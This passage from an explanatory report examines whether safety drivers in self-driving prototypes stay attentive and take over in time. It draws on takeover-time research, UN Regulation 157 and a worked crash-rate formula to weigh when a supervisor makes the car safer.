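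Crash reports show what happens when such a lapse coincides with a failure. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, looked at NTSB reports from 2017 to 2019 on crashes with systems like these and noted that the crashes shared a lack of driver engagement, such as long periods with no hands on the wheel. In the crashes that *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* discusses, investigators named overreliance on the system as a contributing factor and drew attention to how foreseeable such misuse was. These reports are good evidence that inattention contributes to crashes, but they can't show how common inattention is, because investigators rarely see inattentive drivers who don't crash.

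### Professionals

Safety drivers are trained, follow strict rules and could lose their jobs, so they might stay more attentive than owners, but there is little direct evidence on this. Victor and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone who worked as a test driver, presumably because they would have known too much about the car.

Mengdi Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers for "Work with AI and Work for AI" (2023), who described how they coped with defective software and gradually adjusted their view of what the car could do. The researchers concluded that safety drivers have to take on risks that built up earlier in the car's development. Interviews are a good way to learn how drivers think about the job but a poor way to find out how often they look away, since people are unlikely to notice all their lapses and may not admit to the ones they do.

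The camera in the Tempe car gave a more direct measurement, but only of one person on one evening. Uber's records can't show how often other drivers used their phones, because the company seldom checked.

### An outdated picture of the road

A supervisor who looks back at the road does not immediately understand what is happening there. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommended or made the decisions, and then having it fail. People who had left the decisions to the program took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been working without it. They had perceived the basic information about as well, but they understood it less. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less understanding.

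Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone watching a program choose a route can take in the same information as someone who has to choose it, but doesn't have to work out what each piece means for the choice. Similarly, a safety driver may see a cyclist at the kerb without working out where the cyclist will be in three seconds, because the car is supposed to do that.

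In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar fields. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but operators became less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong. These losses were most likely where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A self-driving car is well past that point because it both selects actions and carries them out.

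Results from driving simulators agree with those from the other fields. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers' first response to a hazard came later, and with less time left before a collision, when a Level 2 system was driving than when they drove themselves. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. A supervisor has a reason to wait, because she has to give the car a chance to respond first.

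### Seeing the hazard and not acting

A camera and an alarm would solve most of the problem if supervisors failed only because they looked away. Victor and colleagues tested this with 76 other Volvo employees, all of whom received reminders when they looked away for too long. Some had read a two-page manual that told them to watch the road as they would in normal driving. The others had attended a half-hour class, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road and showed videos of situations where the driver had to step in. Half of those who took the class also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

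After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. Drivers could first see the obstacle 14 seconds before reaching it, as they came through a curve. The car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Rubbish bag | 16 | 5 |
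| Class | Eyes | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class | Eyes | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The groups are too small to compare reliably, and with 76 drivers the true overall share could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road. All five drivers who crashed after reading the manual were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. One of them was about to steer but thought the car would avoid the bag. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to handle it. They compared this to two badminton players each leaving the shuttlecock to the other.

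Experiencing an earlier failure did not reliably correct the prediction. Halfway through the drive, the researchers made the car drift into the next lane for the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 drove into the bag.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. Drivers who crashed reported more trust in the car, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8 for the rest. But they gave those ratings after the crash, when trust was a convenient explanation for what they had just done. Where drivers looked also mattered. Among the people who took the class, 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash.

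The study also had no group that met the obstacle while driving manually, so it is unclear how many people would have hit it anyway. All the participants knew that this was a test. A backup safety driver was on board, there was no other traffic, and two of the five people who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. Someone who lets a car hit a rubbish bag on a test track might well brake for a pedestrian.

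Safety drivers also know that they are supervising a prototype, which should make them more likely to expect a failure, but this knowledge may not be enough. The drivers who took the class had learned that the car could not detect objects in its path, and 16 of the 60 still waited too long, apparently because half an hour of smooth driving influenced them more than the warning did.

### Do the experiments overstate the loss?

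Pipkorn argues that much of the evidence for slow or failed responses comes from driving simulators, which may make the problem look worse than it is. A simulator reproduces motion and distance imperfectly, and its users know they cannot get hurt. Researchers also tend to choose unusually critical situations for simulators, because they could not ethically stage them on a road.

Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, describes two of her own test-track experiments, which used real cars with simulated automation. The results depended on whether the car asked for help. In one experiment, drivers supervised a car that gave no warning of an obstacle, and a third of them crashed, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. In the other, drivers did not have to supervise, and the car asked them to take over shortly before the obstacle came into view. None of them crashed, and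 they responded much as they did after driving manually.

The crash rate among the supervising drivers is consistent with the result from Victor and colleagues but does not independently confirm it. Both experiments received funding from the same Swedish research project, used the same kind of obstacle, and may have included some of the same drivers.

Pipkorn later extended the work to public roads, where drivers again responded successfully to takeover requests. She could not confirm the severe effects that others had seen in simulators after automated driving. The realism of the tests may partly explain this, but in her earlier work she thought the timing of the request mattered more. Her drivers had already taken back control when the obstacle appeared, whereas drivers in many simulator studies had not.

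This is a good objection to pessimism about Level 3 cars that can warn the driver of a problem in time. It is less reassuring about safety drivers, because a prototype can fail silently, without a takeover request, and a third of the drivers in Pipkorn's own research crashed when they got no request.

The loss of attention may also be greater in practice than in these experiments. Victor's drivers supervised for half an hour, and the automation in Pipkorn's takeover experiment ran for less than 15 minutes. A safety driver supervises for hours a day, for months, in a car that may fail too rarely for researchers to wait for a failure in an experiment. But nobody has shown that attention keeps falling at the same rate over such periods, and professional habits may offset some of the loss.

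A takeover request did not restore attention at once either. For up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers in Pipkorn's measurements looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did, partly because they were glancing at the instruments and finding the controls.

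## How long it takes to regain control and understanding

In Pipkorn's study, drivers did not watch the road ahead as much as manual drivers do until at least 15 seconds after a takeover request. Most people start steering or braking much sooner, often before they know the reason for the request.

### The stages of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) described a takeover as a series of stages. The driver notices an alarm or a hazard, works out what it means and chooses a response. She may also have to look back at the road and put her hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal before she can steer or brake. These stages can overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel while she is still working out what is wrong.

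Researchers can use cameras and sensors to record when the driver's gaze moves, her eyes reach the road, her hands reach the wheel, and she first steers or brakes. These measurements don't show when she understands the situation.

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that some researchers count the takeover as complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, typically more than 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of the brake pedal's travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time people need to get their hands ready hardly varies between situations, which suggests that the movement is close to a reflex.

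Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority in a car that seemed to drive itself through traffic jams. When the car signalled them to take over, even these experts almost always pressed the takeover buttons immediately. They looked for the reason while doing so or afterwards, and sometimes never found one.

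### Measured takeover times

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they had little reason to hurry.

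Drivers partly choose how quickly they take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers took over after an average of 2.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.5 seconds when they had 11. Researchers can therefore learn little about how fast people could react in an emergency from the average in an unhurried experiment, or about how long people would like to have from the average in an emergency.

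Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had earlier reviewed 25 studies and found a similar average of 2.96 seconds, with a range of 1.14 to 15 seconds. The studies gave drivers an average of 6.37 seconds to take over. In their own simulator experiment, which involved no emergency, drivers who had only been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Drivers with a secondary task were generally slower, although their times ranged from about 3 to 21 seconds.

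Takeover times are skewed, because a few people take far longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, that individuals may have needed much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions happen among the outliers. A designer who set the time budget at the average would leave a large minority of drivers with too little time.

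Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and people seem to respond faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, with manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These figures are probably the closest to a safety driver's work, but Liang and colleagues used only times that started with a takeover request, so the figures don't show how quickly drivers noticed failures on their own.

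In some tests with real cars, drivers can also anticipate the takeover alarm. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) tested 14 people on an empty track at 30 and 50 km/h. While the car drove, they named the colours of words on a phone, typed text backwards or felt for screws in a bag of chocolate balls. Reaction time depended on both the task and the speed. The alarm always sounded 30 seconds after the automation started, and each person repeated the drive several times, so they had a good idea of when it was coming.

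### Announced requests and silent failures

A driver who hears a takeover request knows immediately that she has to act. In a silent failure, she has to work that out herself. This can take longer than any other stage, because a car that is about to brake looks the same at first as one that has failed to detect an obstacle.

Most published takeover times therefore leave out a large part of the safety driver's task. Zhang and colleagues did include some experiments without a takeover request, timing the response from when the hazard appeared. People responded more slowly in these experiments, and in those with only a visual request, than when the request included a sound or vibration. But average takeover times exclude anyone who never responds. In the test-track experiments without a warning, about three in ten drivers hit the obstacle, which is a more useful result than the average reaction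 time of those who avoided it.

The published times also include some delays that a safety driver should not have. Many participants had to put down a phone or magazine and find the pedals, while a safety driver is supposed to keep her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel. If she does, she should be faster than these participants once she has recognised the failure, but she may still be slower overall if she takes too long to recognise it.

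Safety drivers probably take longer to regain control and understanding as the car improves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf pointed out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that developers correct the dangerous behaviour that safety drivers notice and report. Over time, the remaining failures will tend to be the ones that drivers find hardest to detect and deal with. A safety driver's good record on earlier failures may therefore overstate how well she would handle the remaining ones.

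### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Drivers given little time to take over usually respond quickly but badly. In an experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013), which Liang and colleagues discuss, drivers given 5 seconds took over after an average of 2.1 seconds, and those given 7 seconds took over after 2.9. Gold and colleagues still recommended giving drivers at least 7 seconds, and even then drivers had low situation awareness. Liang and colleagues conclude that too little time can make drivers overreact and, in the worst case, crash.

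Braking too hard is one such overreaction. Researchers often measure safety by how close the car came to a collision, so braking too hard can look like a success because it keeps the car further from the obstacle in front. But it also gives the driver behind less time to stop. Swerving can avoid the obstacle too, but it is dangerous if the driver has not checked the next lane.

A secondary task can affect how well a driver takes over without affecting how quickly. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people returned their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever they had been doing, but drifted further from the centre of the lane after reading or watching a video. In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson (2017) noted that the sudden change from watching to driving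 also sharply increases workload just when the driver has to make a decision.

The Department for Transport also reviewed how long people need for different parts of the job:

| What people had to do | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Grasp the gist of a scene | Within 1 second |
| Take back control on a real road | About 3 seconds on average |
| Take back control after an activity such as playing on a tablet | 5 to 8 seconds |
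| Feel secure enough to resume driving in a simulator | About 12 seconds |
| Reproduce the positions of traffic on a three-lane road | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Judge other vehicles' speeds relative to their own | 20 seconds or more |

The last two figures come from people who watched videos and then had to reconstruct the traffic. This is a stricter test than driving, since a driver can brake for the car in front without knowing where every other car is, though she needs much of that information to change lanes safely.

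The department's own study used simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, with 87 people in the final analysis. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while participants watched a film, played Tetris, read, did puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn. It then signalled them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. Average takeover times for the different activities were roughly 3 to 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds.

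Many people took control before they were ready to drive. Some were still holding a pen or a cup, and others left the film running. They rarely checked their mirrors. At UCL, only 12 per cent of those playing Tetris had completely stopped playing and put the phone away, compared with 83 per cent at Loughborough.

One possible reason is that drivers at UCL took over by moving the wheel or pedals, while those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to give them control. Having to say they were ready may have prompted the Loughborough drivers to put the phone down first. The evidence is weak because the simulators also differed and Loughborough had only 24 participants, but it suggests that a short delay before the car hands over control could be useful.

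### From seconds to metres

At a given speed, a time budget corresponds to a distance travelled. The table below assumes a dry road and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is v² / (2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration.

| | 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 70 mph (31.3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 1 second | 20 m | 31 m |
| Distance covered in 3 seconds | 60 m | 94 m |
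| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 201 m | 313 m |
| Braking distance | 29 m | 70 m |
| Total with a 1-second takeover | 49 m | 101 m |
| Total with a 3-second takeover | 89 m | 164 m |
| Total with a 10-second takeover | 230 m | 383 m |

Suppose a stationary obstacle becomes visible 75 metres ahead, perhaps because the car comes round a bend or the vehicle in front changes lanes. At 45 mph, the driver must start braking within 2.3 seconds to stop in time. At 70 mph, she has less than 0.2 seconds, so stopping is practically impossible, though braking would still soften the impact. If she can see the obstacle from 200 metres, she has 8.5 seconds at 45 mph and 4.2 seconds at 70 mph.

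A safety driver can't use all of that time, because she first has to wait to see whether the car responds. Suppose the car normally brakes for obstacles at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. At 45 mph, it should start braking 67 metres from the obstacle, and the driver has to brake hard by 29 metres. She has 1.9 seconds between the first sign that the car is not braking and her last chance to stop. At 70 mph, she has 3.0 seconds.

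An alert driver who expected the failure could respond in time in both the 45 mph and 70 mph cases. The meta-analysis's average of 2.72 seconds would be too slow in the 45 mph case and leave almost no margin in the 70 mph case, even though most people in those studies had an alarm.

### How UN Regulation 157 sets a time budget

UN Regulation 157 gives drivers much longer to take over. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The driver does not have to monitor the road while the system is on, but must take over when it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The regulation is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

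The Department for Transport explains that the driver has at least ten seconds to take control after the transition demand. If she doesn't, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car can still stop before reaching it. A critical fault in the system or vehicle can also trigger the manoeuvre. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop as soon as the demand begins, but the car can't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a magazine.

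The ten seconds are different from the time a safety driver has to respond to a silent failure. The regulation, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, requires the system to "manage all situations including failures" while it is active. If debris falls from a lorry 50 metres ahead, the car can't give ten seconds' notice and has to brake or steer by itself. If the driver ignores a transition demand, the car should come to a stop, but a safety driver who misses a silent failure may crash.

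This protection works only if the system detects the problem. A Level 3 car that fails to detect an obstacle will not issue a transition demand, and its driver may legitimately be watching a film. The regulation therefore requires the system to be good enough to drive without supervision. Prototypes have not yet been shown to meet that standard.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that the higher speed is only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher limit the system must drive safely for more than twice the distance while it waits the same time for the driver.

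The UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require manufacturers to have a safety case and a safety management system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they establish a shared method for validating automated vehicles. The new rule for vehicle approvals is Regulation 185, and according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the forum's experts amended its fallback requirements shortly before adoption.

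Some cars can still rely on a human under the new rules. Under draft guidance from April 2026, one class of system could transfer control to a "fallback user" when, for example, a police officer directs traffic. The manufacturer would presumably have to show in its safety case that this person gets enough time. That could protect people better than a fixed time would if the manufacturer tests slow and distracted users, but less well if it relies on average takeover times. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a response from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called for the fallback user's role to be clear and the same across countries.

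### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is enough for most people to take hold of the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 17 studies that concluded ten seconds was adequate, and Bloomfield and colleagues put a comfortable time budget at 8 to 10 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared recommended time budgets with drivers' response times. On average, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds and needed another 6 seconds as a buffer, for a total of 8.65 seconds.

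The slowest drivers are the main difficulty. At UCL, people playing Tetris on a handheld phone took 4.58 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 3.18. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed reaction times, about 6 per cent would exceed ten seconds. For people with no activity before the roadworks, the same calculation gives between 1 and 2 per cent. These estimates are rough, especially because some of the data had several peaks, but with a large number of takeovers, a 6 per cent rate would mean many cars stopping on motorways.

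The participants did not know about the ten-second rule and were told to take over when they felt ready and safe. Real drivers who knew the car would stop might hurry more. But the study's car had driven itself for no more than four minutes, and someone absorbed in a film for an hour might be slower.

Ten seconds looks less generous for understanding the road. In the video experiment, people took 20 seconds or more to judge the speed of other traffic, and Pipkorn's drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road normally again. The rule can't guarantee even ten seconds of preparation, because a driver can take control after two. Because most people respond quickly, hasty takeovers may be a bigger problem than late ones.

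Giving drivers more time to take over would not necessarily solve this. Liang and colleagues suggest that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, then level off and get slightly worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car instead predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. But the evidence for the decline is mostly about comfort and efficiency, and nobody has yet measured takeovers across the full range of times. Adapting the time to the driver would also help only when the car can foresee the problem far enough ahead.

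The ten seconds would matter less if drivers kept watching the road anyway. The assessors in a study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues mostly did, although they were allowed to look away. They checked mirrors, watched merging traffic and took control 43 times without being asked, for instance because the car had left a large gap in front. One briefly looked at his phone, but the researchers concluded that the group treated a Level 3 system much like a Level 2 system.

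This is poor evidence about ordinary drivers. The eight assessors judge other people's driving for a living, and their instructions described monitoring the system as their primary task. They had to say their thoughts aloud, which would make it hard to stop paying attention. They sat in the back, behind a screen showing the road, while a hidden professional drove, so the experiment tested when they decided to take over but not how well they drove afterwards. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that average drivers may trust the car too much, and suggest requiring candidates to show they can actively supervise a system before they are allowed to use one that lets them look away.

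## Calculating whether the safety driver still makes the car safer

Poor attention and slow takeovers make a safety driver less reliable, but how much that matters depends on how often the car fails. A driver who misses half of all failures is a serious danger if the car fails every day, but makes little difference if it fails once in ten years.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treated the car and its supervisor as a single system. Part of that system's failure rate is the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the share of those failures that the supervisor doesn't handle successfully. Koopman and Osyk argued that this share rises as the automation fails less often, so improving the car may not make testing safer, as it would if the share stayed fixed.

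### Five regions of failure

They divided a car's development into five regions, depending on how often the automation fails.

| Region | The automation | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails dangerously every few seconds | Should stop the test, since the car doesn't belong on a public road |
| 2 | Fails fairly often, but works or does no harm most of the time | Stays alert because another failure is likely soon, but may respond badly or get tired |
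| 3 | Fails infrequently | May lose focus and respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures | Can be fairly inattentive, because the car usually asks for help |
| 5 | Practically never fails | Is there in case that expectation is wrong |

The third region is the most dangerous. The car still fails often enough to cause a significant number of crashes, but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. Koopman and Osyk called this the "valley of degraded supervision", which is similar to Templeton's "valley of danger". They concluded that a developer should supervise more strictly as the car moves from the second region to the third, by training drivers continually and doing more to keep them vigilant. The need for stricter supervision eases only when the car is nearly as safe as a human driver on its own.

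Koopman and Osyk illustrated this with two hypothetical curves, neither fitted to data. One shows supervisors who cope well as failures become rarer, and the other shows supervisors who cope badly. On the second curve, the supervised car is for a while less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver.

The experiments on rare hazards support the general direction of the curve but reveal little about its shape. In the cockpit simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, a consistently more reliable program did not make people significantly worse at catching its misses, so reliability may hardly affect the supervisor within some ranges.

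### A formula for the supervised crash rate

The product leaves out crashes that the supervisor causes. Adding them gives:

supervised crash rate = λq + μ

As before, λ is the car's dangerous failure rate and q is the share of those failures that the supervisor doesn't stop. The new term, μ, is the number of crashes per million miles that she causes by intervening wrongly, for example by braking hard for a hazard the car was already handling.

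*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, describes a crash that may belong in μ. A Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian at a junction but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype ran into the back of it. She caused a crash if the prototype was about to slow down smoothly, but prevented a much worse one if it was about to hit the pedestrian. We can't tell which from the accident report alone.

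Leaving μ aside for a moment, suppose engineers improve a car so that λ falls from λ₁ to λ₂ while q rises from q₁ to q₂. The supervised crash rate goes up only if:

q₂ / q₁ > λ₁ / λ₂

In other words, q has to grow by a larger factor than λ falls. The following numbers are invented, and all rates are per million miles.

| λ | q | Crashes prevented, λ(1 − q) | Crashes not prevented, λq |
|---|---|---|---|
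| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

From the first row to the second, the car fails a tenth as often, but the supervisor's chance of missing a failure, q, grows 20 times, so crashes double. In each of the next two rows, the car again fails a tenth as often, while q grows only 2.5 times and then 1.8 times, so crashes fall.

Since q can't exceed 1, the valley must end. A supervisor who misses 20 per cent of failures can become at most five times worse, so once the car fails less than a fifth as often as it did when she started, the crash rate is lower than it was then, however inattentive she becomes. A supervisor who misses 1 per cent could become 100 times worse. The risk of a deep valley is therefore greatest when supervision is working very well, which is probably when a company is least worried about supervision.

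Stricter supervision means a lower limit on the supervisor's q. To keep the supervised crash rate at or below a target T, q must be no more than (T − μ) / λ, so the limit loosens as the car improves. With T at 2 and μ at 0.02, the supervisor may miss about 2 per cent of failures when λ is 100, about 20 per cent when λ is 10, and all of them when λ is 1. Koopman and Osyk claim that meeting even the looser limit takes more effort, because a better car is harder to watch.

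### When the requirement does harm

A supervisor prevents λ(1 − q) crashes per million miles and causes μ. She therefore makes the car less safe than it would be alone only if:

λ(1 − q) < μ

With μ at 0.02, this happens only in the last row of the example. She prevents 0.01 crashes per million miles and causes 0.02, so the crash rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11. If λ fell below 0.02, even a supervisor who never missed a failure would cause more crashes than she prevented.

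The extra harm in the last row is small, at one crash per 100 million miles, and it might disappear if the calculation accounted for severity. Hard braking tends to cause low-speed rear-end collisions, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone. If each crash the supervisor caused did a tenth as much damage as each one she prevented, she would still make the car safer.

She could also do harm indirectly, if her presence led the designers to drop a protection that would have prevented more crashes than she does. Uber's test cars, which ran with the Volvo's automatic braking disabled, are an example. Suppose automatic braking would stop a share b of dangerous failures. Replacing it with a supervisor makes the car less safe if:

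λb > λ(1 − q) − μ

The table below compares the options, again with invented numbers, assuming that μ is 0.02 and that automatic braking stops 60 per cent of failures.

| λ (no supervisor or braking) | Supervisor only | Automatic braking only | Supervisor and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 40 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.056 |

Replacing the brakes with a supervisor makes the car safer in the first two rows and less safe in the last two. Using both is best in every row but the last, where the supervisor causes more crashes than she prevents. The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the brakes and the supervisor miss different hazards. Both may have trouble detecting a pedestrian in dark clothes, and the supervisor may pay less attention if she knows the brakes are there. The brakes could also cause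 a few crashes by activating when there is no hazard.

For manual driving, Banerjee and colleagues use a rate of one accident per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million. The car alone is more dangerous than a human driver in the first two rows and safer in the last two. With a supervisor but no automatic braking, the car is safer than a human driver in every row except the second, where it is very slightly worse. At λ = 1, the car alone crashes half as often as a human driver, and a supervisor who misses half of its failures still roughly halves its crash rate.

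This calculation doesn't justify testing prototypes without a safety driver. Koopman's *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) describes "driver-out" safety testing as unsafe. A possible reason, given the formula, is that a developer doesn't know which row its car is in. To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 0.1, it would need to drive about 30 million miles without a crash or a prevented crash.

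Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that λ is 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10. The expected crash rate is 1.09 with nobody on board and 0.30 with a supervisor. Even if she missed nine failures in ten at either value of λ, the supervised rate would be about 1.00. The crashes she would prevent if the car is much worse than it seems outweigh the small harm she does if it is as good as it seems.

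### Failures that differ in kind

A single value of q hides large differences between failures. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its supervisor will be ready to brake at each one. If the car had instead stopped at 999 signs in a row, she would probably not be ready when it drove through the thousandth. Koopman expects people to become complacent about each function separately, so the same supervisor might watch the car closely at motorway exits, where it struggles, and ignore it at traffic lights.

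Some failures, such as a sudden swerve, may happen too fast for even an alert professional to correct. Koopman calls such failures design defects and thinks nobody should blame the supervisor for them. In the formula, q is close to 1 for these failures, however attentive the supervisor is.

Calculating λq separately for each kind of failure and adding the results is therefore more accurate. Suppose a car has nine familiar failures per million miles, of which the supervisor misses 10 per cent, and one surprising failure, which she misses 90 per cent of the time. She fails to prevent 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 crashes per million miles, and her average q is 0.18. The engineers then fix all the familiar failures. Her average q rises to 0.9, although her attention hasn't changed, and crashes halve to 0.9 per million miles.

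So q can rise for two reasons. Engineers may have fixed the easy failures first, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect, in which case the total number of crashes still falls. Or the safety driver may have become worse at catching the failures that remain, and crashes can increase only in this second case. A company that sees its safety drivers missing a growing share of failures needs to know which is happening before it concludes that it is in the valley.

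### What disengagement records can show

The obvious source for λ and q is the disengagement reports that California used to require. Banerjee and colleagues analysed reports from September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 144 cars from 12 manufacturers. The cars drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Dividing 42 by 5,328 gives 0.8 per cent, which looks like an excellent value for q.

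It doesn't measure q, because neither number counts the right events. Many disengagements involved no imminent crash. In one, a software module on a Nissan froze and the driver resumed control safely. On average across manufacturers, the car initiated about 48 per cent of disengagements, and we can't tell from those whether the driver would notice a silent failure. The accidents include cases like one in which a Waymo prototype stopped at a right turn and then edged forward to see the traffic. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn and ran into it.

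The total also combines very different cars. Waymo drove 95 per cent of the miles but had 9 per cent of the disengagements, about one every 2,300 miles. Mercedes-Benz reported 1,360 disengagements in about 2,400 miles, or one every 1.8 miles. Bosch and GM Cruise described all their disengagements as planned tests, but Banerjee and colleagues took this to mean that the tests were planned and the disengagements occurred naturally.

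A more basic problem is that a better car and a worse driver can look the same in the record. A company sees roughly λ(1 − q), the failures its drivers catch, plus any precautionary takeovers. Suppose λ stays at 10 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The drivers now catch four failures per million miles instead of eight, so the car appears twice as good, but crashes have tripled from two to six.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that disengagements may become rarer because drivers trust the car more, even if the system hasn't changed. A literature review in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis in which drivers who lacked trust in the car intervened sooner. According to *Safety Case Templates*, the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles. A rate that low could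 result from a very good car or from an ordinary one whose drivers trust it.

Even a complete and accurate record would contain too few dangerous failures to estimate q well. To estimate a q of about 0.5 to within ten percentage points, a company needs roughly 100 dangerous failures. Collecting that many takes 10 million miles at λ = 10, 100 million at λ = 1 and a billion at λ = 0.1. The car will have changed long before then. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that developers usually update their cars during road tests, so a constant failure rate is only an approximation.

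### Replaying takeovers in simulation

A developer with full access to its own data can do better by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

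For each disengagement, Waymo fed the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data into the software version running at the time, and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model predicted how that person would have braked or swerved. Waymo then checked whether the two would still have touched.

More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements would have ended without contact even if the operator had not taken over. In the other 27, the operator prevented contact. These figures imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles, although Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones. Treating each one as a dangerous failure would overestimate λ about a thousandfold.

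The cars also had 20 real contacts, 19 of them with an operator on board. If those 19 would have happened without an operator, λ was 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 7.5 per million, and the operators failed to prevent 41 per cent of the 46.

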